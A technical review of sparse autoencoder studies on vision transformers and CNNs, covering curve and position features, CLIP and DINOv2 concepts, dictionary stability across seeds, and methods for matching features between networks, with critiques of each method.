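The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University described it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's objection is about much larger models and doesn't count against the InceptionV1 result. A more relevant problem is that "easily interpretable" depends on how broad a description one accepts, since one observer may see a V shape where another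 sees a cat and a car. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoided part of this problem in language models by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

If Cammarata is right, the advantage of SAE features over neurons may partly reflect the architecture of one old CNN. We could test this by training SAEs in the same way on the original and the improved InceptionV1, then comparing features with neurons in each. The curve results don't depend on the outcome, because neurons that sample orientation coarsely leave gaps between orientations with or without superposition.

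### Findings to test in a Vision Transformer

Researchers have applied SAEs to few CNNs, and nearly all the detailed findings come from InceptionV1. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Some of the SAE's features were interpretable, and others were still polysemantic. This shows that SAEs can be applied to a modern CNN, but the study used a late layer of a specialized classifier, so it can't show whether the early-layer findings hold beyond InceptionV1.

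Branch specialization has no direct equivalent in a standard ViT, which has no parallel filters of different sizes. The other findings can be treated as predictions about ViTs. For comparisons with neurons, the hidden units of a ViT's MLPs are the best counterpart to a CNN's channels, because they also pass through a nonlinear function individually.

1. Complete curve families: when shown the same synthetic curves, SAE features in one layer respond to every orientation from 0° to 360°, including orientations for which no single neuron has a strong preference. The number of features is not part of the prediction, since it depends on the dictionary.
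2. Cleaner features than neurons: for randomly chosen features and neurons from the same layer, a single description fits more of the images that activate the feature, at weak activations as well as strong ones.
3. Features hidden at the neuron level: some SAE features respond selectively to a pattern that no single neuron in the layer detects equally well, and their directions combine several neurons.

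## What sparse autoencoders have found in Vision Transformers

Before testing these predictions in a ViT, researchers must choose which vectors to give the SAE. Every position in a convolutional layer's grid has the same role, but a ViT has patch tokens and usually a CLS token. An SAE trained on one kind of token may tell us little about the other. Patch tokens are better for finding where in an image a feature is active, and the CLS token is better for finding what information about the whole image reaches the classifier.

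Most studies train sparse autoencoders on vectors from the residual stream, which provides the input to later layers. Its constant width also lets researchers compare a feature's direction in one layer with directions in the next. The drawback is that a feature found in layer 8 may have entered the stream in layer 2 and stayed there.

Position embeddings add each token's location to its vector, so the SAE has to reconstruct location as well as content. Global information can also end up in patch tokens, as Järve and colleagues note. In large ViTs, it often collects in a few patch tokens from plain background areas, whose vectors are much longer than the rest. For the same relative error, a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much squared error, so a few of these tokens can dominate an SAE's training. Rescaling all vectors to a similar length reduces the problem, as does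 using a network with registers, which are extra tokens that can store global information instead.

### Rating features against neurons

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) surveys about 6,600 features by hand. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on all tokens at each layer of three networks: a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. They chose dictionary sizes and values of $k$ that kept the fraction of variance unexplained below 0.15. They described 200 features per layer, so the total implies 11 layers per network, one fewer than the number of blocks.

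They also tested whether features are easier to interpret than raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 examples at random from both, without showing raters which was which. Raters judged whether each example was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). The researchers rated the examples themselves, as did 16 students with no background in the field. Both groups rated features clearly higher than neurons in every layer.

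Each example showed the images, individual patches and categories with the strongest activations. The patches were important in early layers, where a feature may be active on only one patch of a photograph, so someone who sees only the whole photograph cannot tell what the feature responds to.

Middle layers scored lower than early and late ones. The researchers say many features there respond to things that are hard to recognize or name, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. That may be right, but a low rating could also mean that a feature was badly learned.

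This survey is better evidence than the hand-picked comparisons from InceptionV1 because the sample was random and the raters were blinded. But the neurons seem to be individual dimensions of the residual stream, not hidden units of the MLPs, which would make them a weak baseline. The raters also saw only the strongest activations. So the survey supports the prediction that features are cleaner than neurons, but it doesn't yet show this for weak activations or for MLP hidden units, the neurons most like a CNN's.

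According to the descriptions, early features mostly respond to color, lines and other simple patterns within a patch, while later ones respond to objects and their parts. Earlier work had found the same progression in CNNs. One feature in layer 5 (counting from 0) responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The mix of categories was similar in all three networks, even though they were trained differently.

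### Curves at every angle

To test curve detectors, the researchers made synthetic images in which each patch contained a curve, and varied the curves' angle and curvature. For each angle, they recorded a feature's highest activation across all patches and curvatures. They plotted the results around a circle, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for InceptionV1. Each curve detector in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle.

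This confirms half of the prediction about complete curve families. The other half was that some features would respond to orientations that no single neuron strongly prefers. The researchers didn't plot the neurons, so we don't know whether the ViT's neurons miss some orientations that the SAE features cover, as InceptionV1's do.

The two tests also differ in ways that make the ViT's result easier to obtain. The plot uses the highest activation at each angle, so a single curve that strongly activates the feature gives a high value, even if the feature doesn't respond to other curves at that angle. The test curves fit inside a patch. A longer curve that crosses four patches would show whether the ViT joins the pieces or only recognizes short arcs.

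### Position detectors

To find features that respond to location, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity reveals about where a token is:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally active at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the left half of the image and never in the right half scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The researchers classified features with scores above 0.05 as position detectors.

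In early layers, these features respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers they cover broader areas, probably because attention has mixed information from different positions. Together, the features cover the whole grid.

The threshold can exclude features that track position and admit features that track content. A feature that is always active on one of the 196 patches and never on the others scores only about 0.03 and fails, although no feature could be more specific about location. A sky feature that was active on 30% of the patches in the upper half of photographs and 2% in the lower half would score about 0.085 and pass. The researchers report that other thresholds gave similar results, since position detectors were well separated from other features. Shifting the photographs up, down and sideways would still be a useful check, because a sky feature would follow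 the sky while a position detector would stay active on the same patches.

The survey compares these features with position detectors in language models, not with anything in a CNN. The SAE studies of InceptionV1 don't report any such features, but they didn't test for them. A CNN has no position embeddings, but it can get some information about location from the zeros that most convolutional layers add around the border of their input. Running the same calculation on InceptionV1's SAE features would show whether any of them use this information.

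### A corner that has to fit the patch grid

One feature in the supervised ViT's first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner is split across several patches.

One would expect this from a network that first cuts the image into patches. A corner 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high can sit in 16 × 16 = 256 positions relative to a grid of 16-pixel patches, but it fits inside one patch in only 9 × 9 = 81 of them, about a third. In a CNN, moving the corner mostly moves the response with it.

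The researchers give this as an example and don't report a systematic test. Moving a corner one pixel at a time through all 256 positions would show how sharply the response drops, and whether other features take over when the corner crosses a patch border. The same test would also be useful on a ConvNeXt, a CNN that starts by cutting the image into 4 × 4 patches. If its early features depend on that finer grid, the cause is the patches and not attention.

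### Countries and car crashes in CLIP

CLIP and DINOv2 have a similar mix of feature categories, but their individual features can still differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of each network. One CLIP feature responds to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the sidewalk pattern at Copacabana, but not to pictures of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

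Stevens and colleagues looked in DINOv2 for counterparts to CLIP's "Brazil" and "accident" features. The closest feature to "Brazil" responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. The closest feature to "accident" missed some of the examples. The researchers conclude that captions lead CLIP to group images by meaning even when the images look very different, whereas DINOv2 is trained without them.

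Captions are a plausible cause, since images of a flag and a beach have little in common except the words people use for them. But the two networks were also trained on different images, and failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination of features. Both SAEs were trained on ImageNet, which is organized around objects and animals, so they are less likely to learn a single feature for a country. A linear probe for Brazilian scenes, trained on DINOv2's original activations, would test more directly whether the network has the information.

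The comparison does not test the effect of architecture, because both networks are ViTs. Training an SAE on one of OpenAI's CLIP ResNets would show whether country features also appear in a CNN that learned from captions.

### Groups of categories in the CLS token

ImageNet's categories belong to a hierarchy, in which a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features follow it. They trained a separate SAE on the CLS token in each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2. For each feature, they found the smallest branch of the hierarchy that contains every category the feature responds to, and calculated

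$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories the feature responds to}}{\text{all categories in that branch}}$$

One feature in layer 24 responds to 7 of ImageNet's 59 bird categories, giving it a coverage of 0.119. A feature that responded to all 59 and nothing else would have a coverage of 1.

In early layers, the CLS token contained almost no usable information about the image. Linear probes couldn't classify from it, and the SAE needed very few active features to reconstruct it. This fits the finding of Raghu and colleagues that the CLS token passes almost unchanged through the first half of a ViT. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single category or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one category and had full coverage, for groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion says that early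 layers follow the hierarchy more closely, which contradicts these results.)

Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original dimensions. The SAE features did best, but 479 is only about one feature in a thousand. It's unclear whether this count includes features that respond to a single category, which automatically score 1. The measure can also be too strict. If a whale feature also responds to one kind of truck, the smallest branch that contains both is very large, and the coverage falls close to zero.

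In a companion paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either a network's final output or the SAE features computed from it. They tested the classifiers on new photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) and artistic renditions (ImageNet-R).

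| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2, SAE features | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, SAE features | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet, SAE features | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

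The results are mixed, although the paper presents them as evidence that SAE features generalize better. For DINOv2, the features improve scores on three of the four shifted datasets but lower them by almost 9 points on artistic renditions. For CLIP, they improve scores on two datasets and lower them on the other two. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet photographs, so they may discard information that matters mainly for paintings and cartoons.

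The ResNet does worse with SAE features on every dataset. Olson and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained only on ImageNet, which gave it less general features. Their study is one of the few to train SAEs on both CNNs and ViTs. But because the ResNet differs from the ViTs in its training images and objective as well as its architecture, its worse results are not evidence that SAEs suit CNNs less well.

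### How many features are active at once

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released *Prisma*, a toolkit for studying ViTs that includes more than 80 trained SAEs. These SAEs cover all twelve layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and a DINO model, with separate versions for CLIP's CLS and patch tokens. In one series trained only on the CLS token, the share of dictionary features that ever became active rose from 4% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the last, further evidence that this token gains information mainly in later layers.

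Joseph and colleagues also report that vision SAEs need far more active features than language SAEs. Their SAEs used roughly 500 or more per patch, while SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 use 12 to 74 per token. They suggest several possible reasons, including that each image token covers more of the input. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into only 49 patches.

But the number of active features depends heavily on how closely the SAE has to match the original activations. Most of the patch-token SAEs had a very small activity penalty and explained about 99% of the variance. In the one layer where the penalty was much larger, the SAE used 89 features and explained 72%. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's final layer with 8 active features per token. The networks and layers differ, so this doesn't settle how sparse ViT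 representations are, but it does show that several hundred active features aren't always necessary.

In some layers, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction slightly lowered the network's loss. The largest drop in the CLS series with $k$ = 64 was from 6.762 to 6.758. Guessing evenly among 1,000 categories gives a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$, so this loss barely reflects CLIP's knowledge of the categories. The improvement is about 3% of the small gap between CLIP's original loss and that of guessing. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise. It may also drop information that CLIP needs for other images but not for ImageNet's.

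### Features that change layers during training

These studies all examine fully trained networks. Järve and colleagues instead followed features through training, in a small 12-layer ViT trained on ImageNet classification for 300 epochs. They trained SAEs with 960 features on the CLS token at each layer and at many checkpoints.

To follow a feature across layers and checkpoints, they ranked the test images by how strongly each one activated it, then looked for a similar ranking in another layer or checkpoint. They both applied the original SAE there and searched for the best match in an SAE trained there, and kept the higher score. The first method relies on the residual stream's constant width, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a ResNet.

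Some features migrated during training, so the layer where they were easiest to detect changed. Most of this migration happened early in training. It was mainly toward earlier layers, and the average shift reached 2.5 layers at its largest. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point. Features in the last layers settled first. The share of features that responded mainly to one category rose from 8% (70 of 825) after the first pass to 33% (461 of 1,406) at the end.

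The direction of movement suggests that, during training, information becomes readable in the late layers first and in earlier layers only afterward. But picking the best of 960 candidates gives a fairly high score even for unrelated features, much as picking the best pair of layers inflates CKA. Repeating the search with shuffled images would show how high that score is. The results also come from a single small network, and no one has followed SAE features through a CNN's training in the same way.

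### Features that are active away from the object

Fel and colleagues trained their SAE on all the tokens in the last layer of DINOv2-B: 256 patches, the CLS token and four registers. The dictionary has 32,000 features. To find which features matter for a task, they multiplied each feature's average activation by the weight a linear classifier gives its direction.

For several animal categories, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Its activation disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, so it was not simply detecting background. They call this an "Elsewhere" feature because it signals that the animal is in the image but not in this patch.

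A token can contain such a feature only if it has received information from other parts of the image. This agrees with the attention-blocking experiments of Doshi and colleagues, in which DINOv2's middle layers made patches depend on distant ones. Because the information can come from elsewhere in the image, a map of where a feature is active may not show what it responds to. Late CNN layers have receptive fields large enough to produce the same pattern, but SAE studies of CNNs haven't tested for it.

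Hundreds of features were active only on registers, while just one was active only on the CLS token. The register features responded to properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or artistic style. Three features were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. These three features are hardly sparse, which suggests that DINOv2 encodes some location information in every image, alongside features that are active only occasionally.

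### Are features independent directions?

The linear representation hypothesis states the idea of superposition formally, with each activation vector as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ that are nearly at right angles:

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad |d_i\cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i\neq j, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ nonzero}$$

Fel and colleagues found that their dictionary could represent the model's activations as sums of features, but that the features' directions were not evenly spread. Training the dictionary made them less evenly spread than they were at the start. Some features form clusters that point in similar directions, and some pairs with opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in almost opposite directions. The 100 most important features for a task occupy far fewer dimensions than 100 random features.

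They propose a different picture, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In it, a token is a sum of several mixtures, each made from its own group of landmarks:

$$x = \sum_{g\in S}\sum_j z_{gj}\,a_{gj}, \qquad z_{gj}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{gj} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use, and $a_{gj}$ is landmark $j$ in group $g$. A patch of rabbit fur might be 80% "rabbit" and 20% "fox" in the animal group, plus 50% "brown" and 50% "white" in the color group. The rabbit share cannot exceed 100%, whereas in the usual picture a rabbit feature can grow without limit. Going past 100% in the same direction leads away from anything the network normally produces.

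The idea comes partly from attention, since each head outputs a mixture of value vectors and the layer adds these mixtures together. But the value vectors change with every image, so a head doesn't have a fixed set of landmarks. The residual stream also contains the MLPs' outputs.

If the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations aren't enough to identify the landmarks. In the rabbit example, we could add any vector to every animal landmark and subtract it from every color landmark without changing the tokens. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest also using the attention weights and earlier layers to recover the groups.

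The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and parts of it are weaker than they look. Ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens about as well as the SAE did, but the landmarks were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images. Ten principal components per image would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also found that a straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighboring tokens stays close to it. That second result is almost guaranteed, because the path consists of steps between real tokens. Finally, their SAE builds each direction from averages of real activations, which may cause some of the clustering. Training an ordinary SAE on the same tokens would show how much.

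The objection to independent directions doesn't depend on the new hypothesis being right. The opposite pairs and clusters in DINOv2 suggest that the problem with counting curve features in InceptionV1 isn't limited to curves or to CNNs.

### What top-activating images can't prove

Apart from the curve test and the calculations on positions and categories, most of these descriptions come from looking at the images that most strongly activate a feature. A "yes" from a rater means the rater saw a pattern in those images, but that pattern may not be what activates the feature, and another rater may have seen a different one. A stricter test would have people use the description to predict which new images activate the feature.

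The descriptions also depend on which photographs researchers search. With a different collection, DINOv2's lamp feature might have looked like a Brazil feature. Top-activating images also cannot show whether the network uses a feature.

### Which findings the two designs share

Few of the findings show that a feature exists only in ViTs. To show that, researchers would have to look for the feature in CNNs without finding it, or the feature would have to depend on a part that CNNs lack.

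| Finding | Vision Transformers | CNNs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve features for a wide range of orientations | Supervised ViT | InceptionV1 | Found in both |
| Features easier to interpret than neurons | Blind ratings | Selected examples | Found in both |
| Features active only on registers or the CLS token | DINOv2 | No such tokens | Only in ViTs |
| Corner feature that depends on the patch grid | One example | Not tested in ConvNeXt | Only in ViTs so far |
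| Position detectors | All three surveyed networks | Not tested | Not yet looked for in CNNs |
| "Elsewhere" features | DINOv2 | Not tested | Not yet looked for in CNNs |
| Country features | CLIP | Not tested with SAEs | Not yet looked for in CNNs |
| Groups of related categories, layer by layer | DINOv2 | Not tested with SAEs | Not yet looked for in CNNs |
| Features that no single neuron matches | Not tested | InceptionV1 | Not yet looked for in ViTs |

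The last row is the third prediction from InceptionV1. Testing it would require training an SAE on the hidden units of a ViT's MLP, then finding the unit whose activations best match each SAE feature. The synthetic curves would be a good place to start because they would show directly whether an SAE feature responds to an angle that no hidden unit responds to.

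## Whether the same features reappear in another run, network or brain

Before comparing SAE features across two networks, researchers need to know how much the features differ between two SAEs trained on the same network. Suppose an SAE trained on a CLIP ViT has a country feature, and one trained on a CLIP ResNet doesn't. The difference could be due to architecture or to chance, because SAE training starts from random weights. A second SAE trained on the same ViT from different random weights (another seed) might also lack the feature, in which case the feature couldn't support a claim about architecture.

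The network also started from random weights, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a new seed can change which images dominate a ResNet's activations. A claim about CNNs or ViTs in general has to hold for a newly trained network as well as a newly trained SAE.

### Two SAEs for one network

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, four times each, changing only the seed. They measured the agreement between two dictionaries as

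$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big|$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the $m$ directions of the two dictionaries, all of length 1, and $\pi$ pairs each direction in one with exactly one direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. Identical dictionaries score 1, and unrelated ones score slightly above 0 because each direction has many possible partners. Among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of a little over 0.1 with it.

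| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE (a learned threshold for each feature) | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF (an older factorization method) | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF (another older method) | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The TopK SAE reconstructs activations much better than the older methods but is far less stable. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that about half of its features reappear in a new run. The average cosine similarity of 0.54 between matched features can't show this on its own, since every matched pair could have a similarity of 0.54.

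Counting the features that have a close partner is more informative. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features whose best partner has a cosine similarity above 0.7. It also reports a stricter count, which requires the encoder and decoder directions to give the same pairing, both with similarities above 0.7. A cutoff of 0.7 is still fairly loose, since it accepts directions 45° apart.

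Stability also depends on how many features the SAE may use at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features and 56% with 128, but almost none were stable with 256. Most of the patch-token SAEs that Joseph and colleagues released use roughly 500 or more active features. These SAEs have different dictionaries and were trained on different networks, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but retraining them with new seeds would be worthwhile before relying on any single feature.

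Some unstable features may still reflect real structure in the network. Suppose a network represents curve orientation in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°. Every best match has a cosine of 0.71, yet both SAEs have found the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, showed with a synthetic model that SAEs can recover such a subspace consistently even when individual features change with the seed. In trained models, they found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. For a family such as the curve features, it therefore makes more sense to compare the subspaces of two networks than to compare features one by one.

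### Directions built from real activations

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. The archetypal SAE proposed by Fel and colleagues instead makes every direction a weighted average of real activations. Its relaxed version, used in the table, allows a small deviation:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

The rows of $D$ are the feature directions. The rows of $C$ are 32,000 typical activations, found by k-means clustering, which groups similar vectors and averages each group. $W$ contains the weights, and $\Lambda$ is a correction of limited size. Training changes $W$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$.

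The relaxed archetypal SAE was also useful for CNNs. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the dictionary's directions match those the network's classifier uses, by taking the average cosine between each category's classifier weights and the closest direction. With 32,000 features, the score rose from 0.17 with a TopK SAE to 0.56 with the relaxed archetypal SAE for ConvNeXt, from 0.31 to 0.62 for ResNet-50, and from 0.29 to 0.50 for a ViT. The TopK scores differ more between the two CNNs than between ResNet-50 and the ViT, so a difference between one CNN and one ViT on such a measure would be weak evidence about architecture.

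The reason for the improved stability is disputed. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes it to the starting point rather than the averaging. On DINOv2, ordinary SAEs with random starts scored 0.433 and archetypal SAEs scored 0.243, where lower values mean better agreement. Without the constraint that keeps directions within the range of real activations, the archetypal SAE scored 0.068. An ordinary TopK SAE whose directions started at the k-means centers also scored 0.068.

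This fits the code published with *Archetypal SAE*, in which each direction starts at one of the cluster centers. If two runs share the same centers, they begin with the same dictionary, and some of their agreement may arise because neither moved far from it. A shared start helps make features reproducible, but it also makes the runs less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the features belong to the network. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would be a fairer test. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding instead of SAEs to find consistent features.

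### The same direction can have a different effect

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what features do. Li removed a feature from a ViT's activations and recorded the change $\delta$ in the network's final tokens. Then, starting again from the original activations, Li removed the feature's partner from another SAE and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error is

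$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25.

Calculating the same error at the layer where the SAE was trained shows why matching directions aren't enough. The error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features have identical directions and activate with the same strength on 100 tokens each, but only 50 of those tokens are shared. Then $c = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so the error is 1, the same as if nothing had been removed.

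Li tested two layers of DINOv2 and one of SigLIP, with five SAEs and 2,560 pairs for each of the three settings. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE's directions stayed random or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. The passing pairs are therefore not a product of the matching procedure. The shuffled control is particularly convincing because it uses the same trained SAEs.

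The share of features that pass could be higher for SAEs trained on more data. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, about a million tokens for DINOv2, and *Neighbor Crowding* found that stability generally rose with more training tokens in SAEs with 64 and 128 active features. Li didn't test any CNNs, so it's unclear whether CNN features reappear with a new seed more or less often than ViT features.

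### Matching features between networks

Features from two SAEs trained on the same layer can be compared by the cosine between their directions. This doesn't work for SAEs from different networks, because the networks' units don't match up, so researchers show both networks the same images and compare when the features are active.

The simplest measure is the correlation between two features' activations. It can miss information that both networks represent but divide differently among their features. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) gives the example of a dog's ears and snout, which one dictionary may combine into one feature and another may separate. If ears and snouts varied independently and by equal amounts, the combined feature would correlate at only 0.71 with each separate feature. Correlation can also be misleadingly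 high. A sand feature and a sea feature are active on many of the same photographs, and only images of deserts or open water would distinguish them.

One-to-one assignment adds another problem, because it maximizes total similarity rather than the similarity of each pair. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The best total comes from pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, so A1 doesn't get its closest match. The algorithm also pairs features that have no real counterpart.

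A dictionary trained on several networks at once removes the need to match features afterwards, but its training favors features that the networks can share. The dictionary may combine two related features into one or leave out a feature that is important in only one network.

### Neurons shared by ResNets and ViTs

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for matching individual neurons across three ResNet-50s (trained with labels, with DINO and with CLIP), two ViTs (trained with DINO and with masked reconstruction, or MAE) and three image generators. The researchers generated 1,600 images, resized the activation maps to a common grid and correlated neurons' activations across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches, then linked the networks through neurons in a generator. They typically found around 50 concepts per dataset, including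 heads, hands, contours and the color red.

This is direct evidence that some features occur in both CNNs and ViTs, even with different training objectives. The maps for one concept highlight the same part of the image in each network, which would be unlikely if the matches were accidental. But the matching rule alone can accept many chance matches. If two networks had 1,000 unrelated neurons each, with random correlations between them, about 500 pairs would still be each other's closest match, because the largest value in a row of the correlation table has about an even chance of being the largest in its column. Allowing five closest matches instead of one accepts even more. Shuffling the images for one of the networks would show how strong a correlation has to be before it is unlikely to arise by chance.

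The number 50 is also hard to interpret as a measure of similarity. A concept counts only if the generator has a neuron for it, and the method would miss any concept that the networks represent with combinations of neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies Rosetta neurons in larger models, but its image examples pair ViTs with diffusion transformers, so they don't extend the comparison with CNNs.

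### Concepts in ResNet-50 and ViT-S

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two ImageNet-trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, in more detail. For each category, they cut photographs into patches and recorded each network's activations in its second-to-last layer. They then divided these activations into ten concepts with CRAFT, which uses non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE.

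To test whether the ViT shares a ResNet concept, they fitted a sparse linear formula that predicts the concept's strength from all the ViT's activations, then correlated the predictions with the actual values. They also did the reverse. This solves the problem with ears and snouts because the formula can add the two features together. In a control experiment, they trained one network to associate a pink square with a type of duck and another to ignore it. The second network's activations couldn't predict the first network's pink-square concept (similarity of about 0), but they predicted two of its other concepts for the same bird well.

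Most concepts in the ResNet-50 and the ViT had medium or high similarity, generally above 0.6, but some that mattered for one network's decisions were hard to predict from the other. For example, a ResNet-50 concept for barbells responded to hands lifting the weights, but the prediction of it from the ViT responded too strongly to weight plates and gym equipment without people. The ResNet-50 also couldn't reproduce a ViT concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries.

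The researchers also replaced a concept's values in one network with values predicted from the other. The first network's classifications changed more when the concept was important and poorly predicted. The differences between the networks therefore affect classification, at least in the last layers.

However, they don't necessarily come from the architecture. Kondapaneni and colleagues found other important but poorly predicted concepts when comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and a small ViT with a large one. The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S also used only one network of each kind. Two ResNet-18s trained on bird photographs from different seeds had highly similar concepts, but adding photographs of cars to one network's training made the concepts much less similar. Training several ResNet-50s and ViT-S models with different seeds would show whether the barbell concept is typical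 of ResNets or peculiar to this one.

A prediction could also fail even if the ViT has the concept. The formula is linear and penalizes the use of many activations, so it could miss information that is present in a more complicated form.

### One dictionary for three networks

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary jointly on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. All three are ViTs, so the study shows what different kinds of training have in common but doesn't test whether CNNs share it.

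DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT each have their own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 features. Each training step encodes the activations of one network, chosen at random, and uses the resulting feature activations to reconstruct the corresponding tokens of all three. For example, if feature 500 is active for a DINOv2 token on a dog's face, it should also help to reconstruct the SigLIP and supervised ViT tokens for the same patch.

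To count shared features, the researchers calculated

$$\mathrm{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_k^{(i)}\log p_k^{(i)}$$

where $p_k^{(i)}$ is the share of feature $k$'s activations that come from network $i$. A feature that is active equally often in all three networks scores 1. One that is active equally often in two and never in the third scores 0.63. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 features were at the maximum, and there was a second group around 0.6. Few features belonged to just one network.

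A feature that is active equally often in each network may still respond to different things. It could be active on 300 patches in each network without a single patch in common. The researchers also measured how often a feature is active in all three networks on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this was 50% to 80% of the time. The overall shares were 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the supervised ViT and 34% for SigLIP. The networks share a core of features, but it is much smaller than the count of 1,000 suggests.

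More important features were active together more often, with a correlation of 0.63 (0.89 among features that were often active together). This is partly because the measure of importance uses average activation, which is higher for features that are active more often, and those features also have more chances to be active together.

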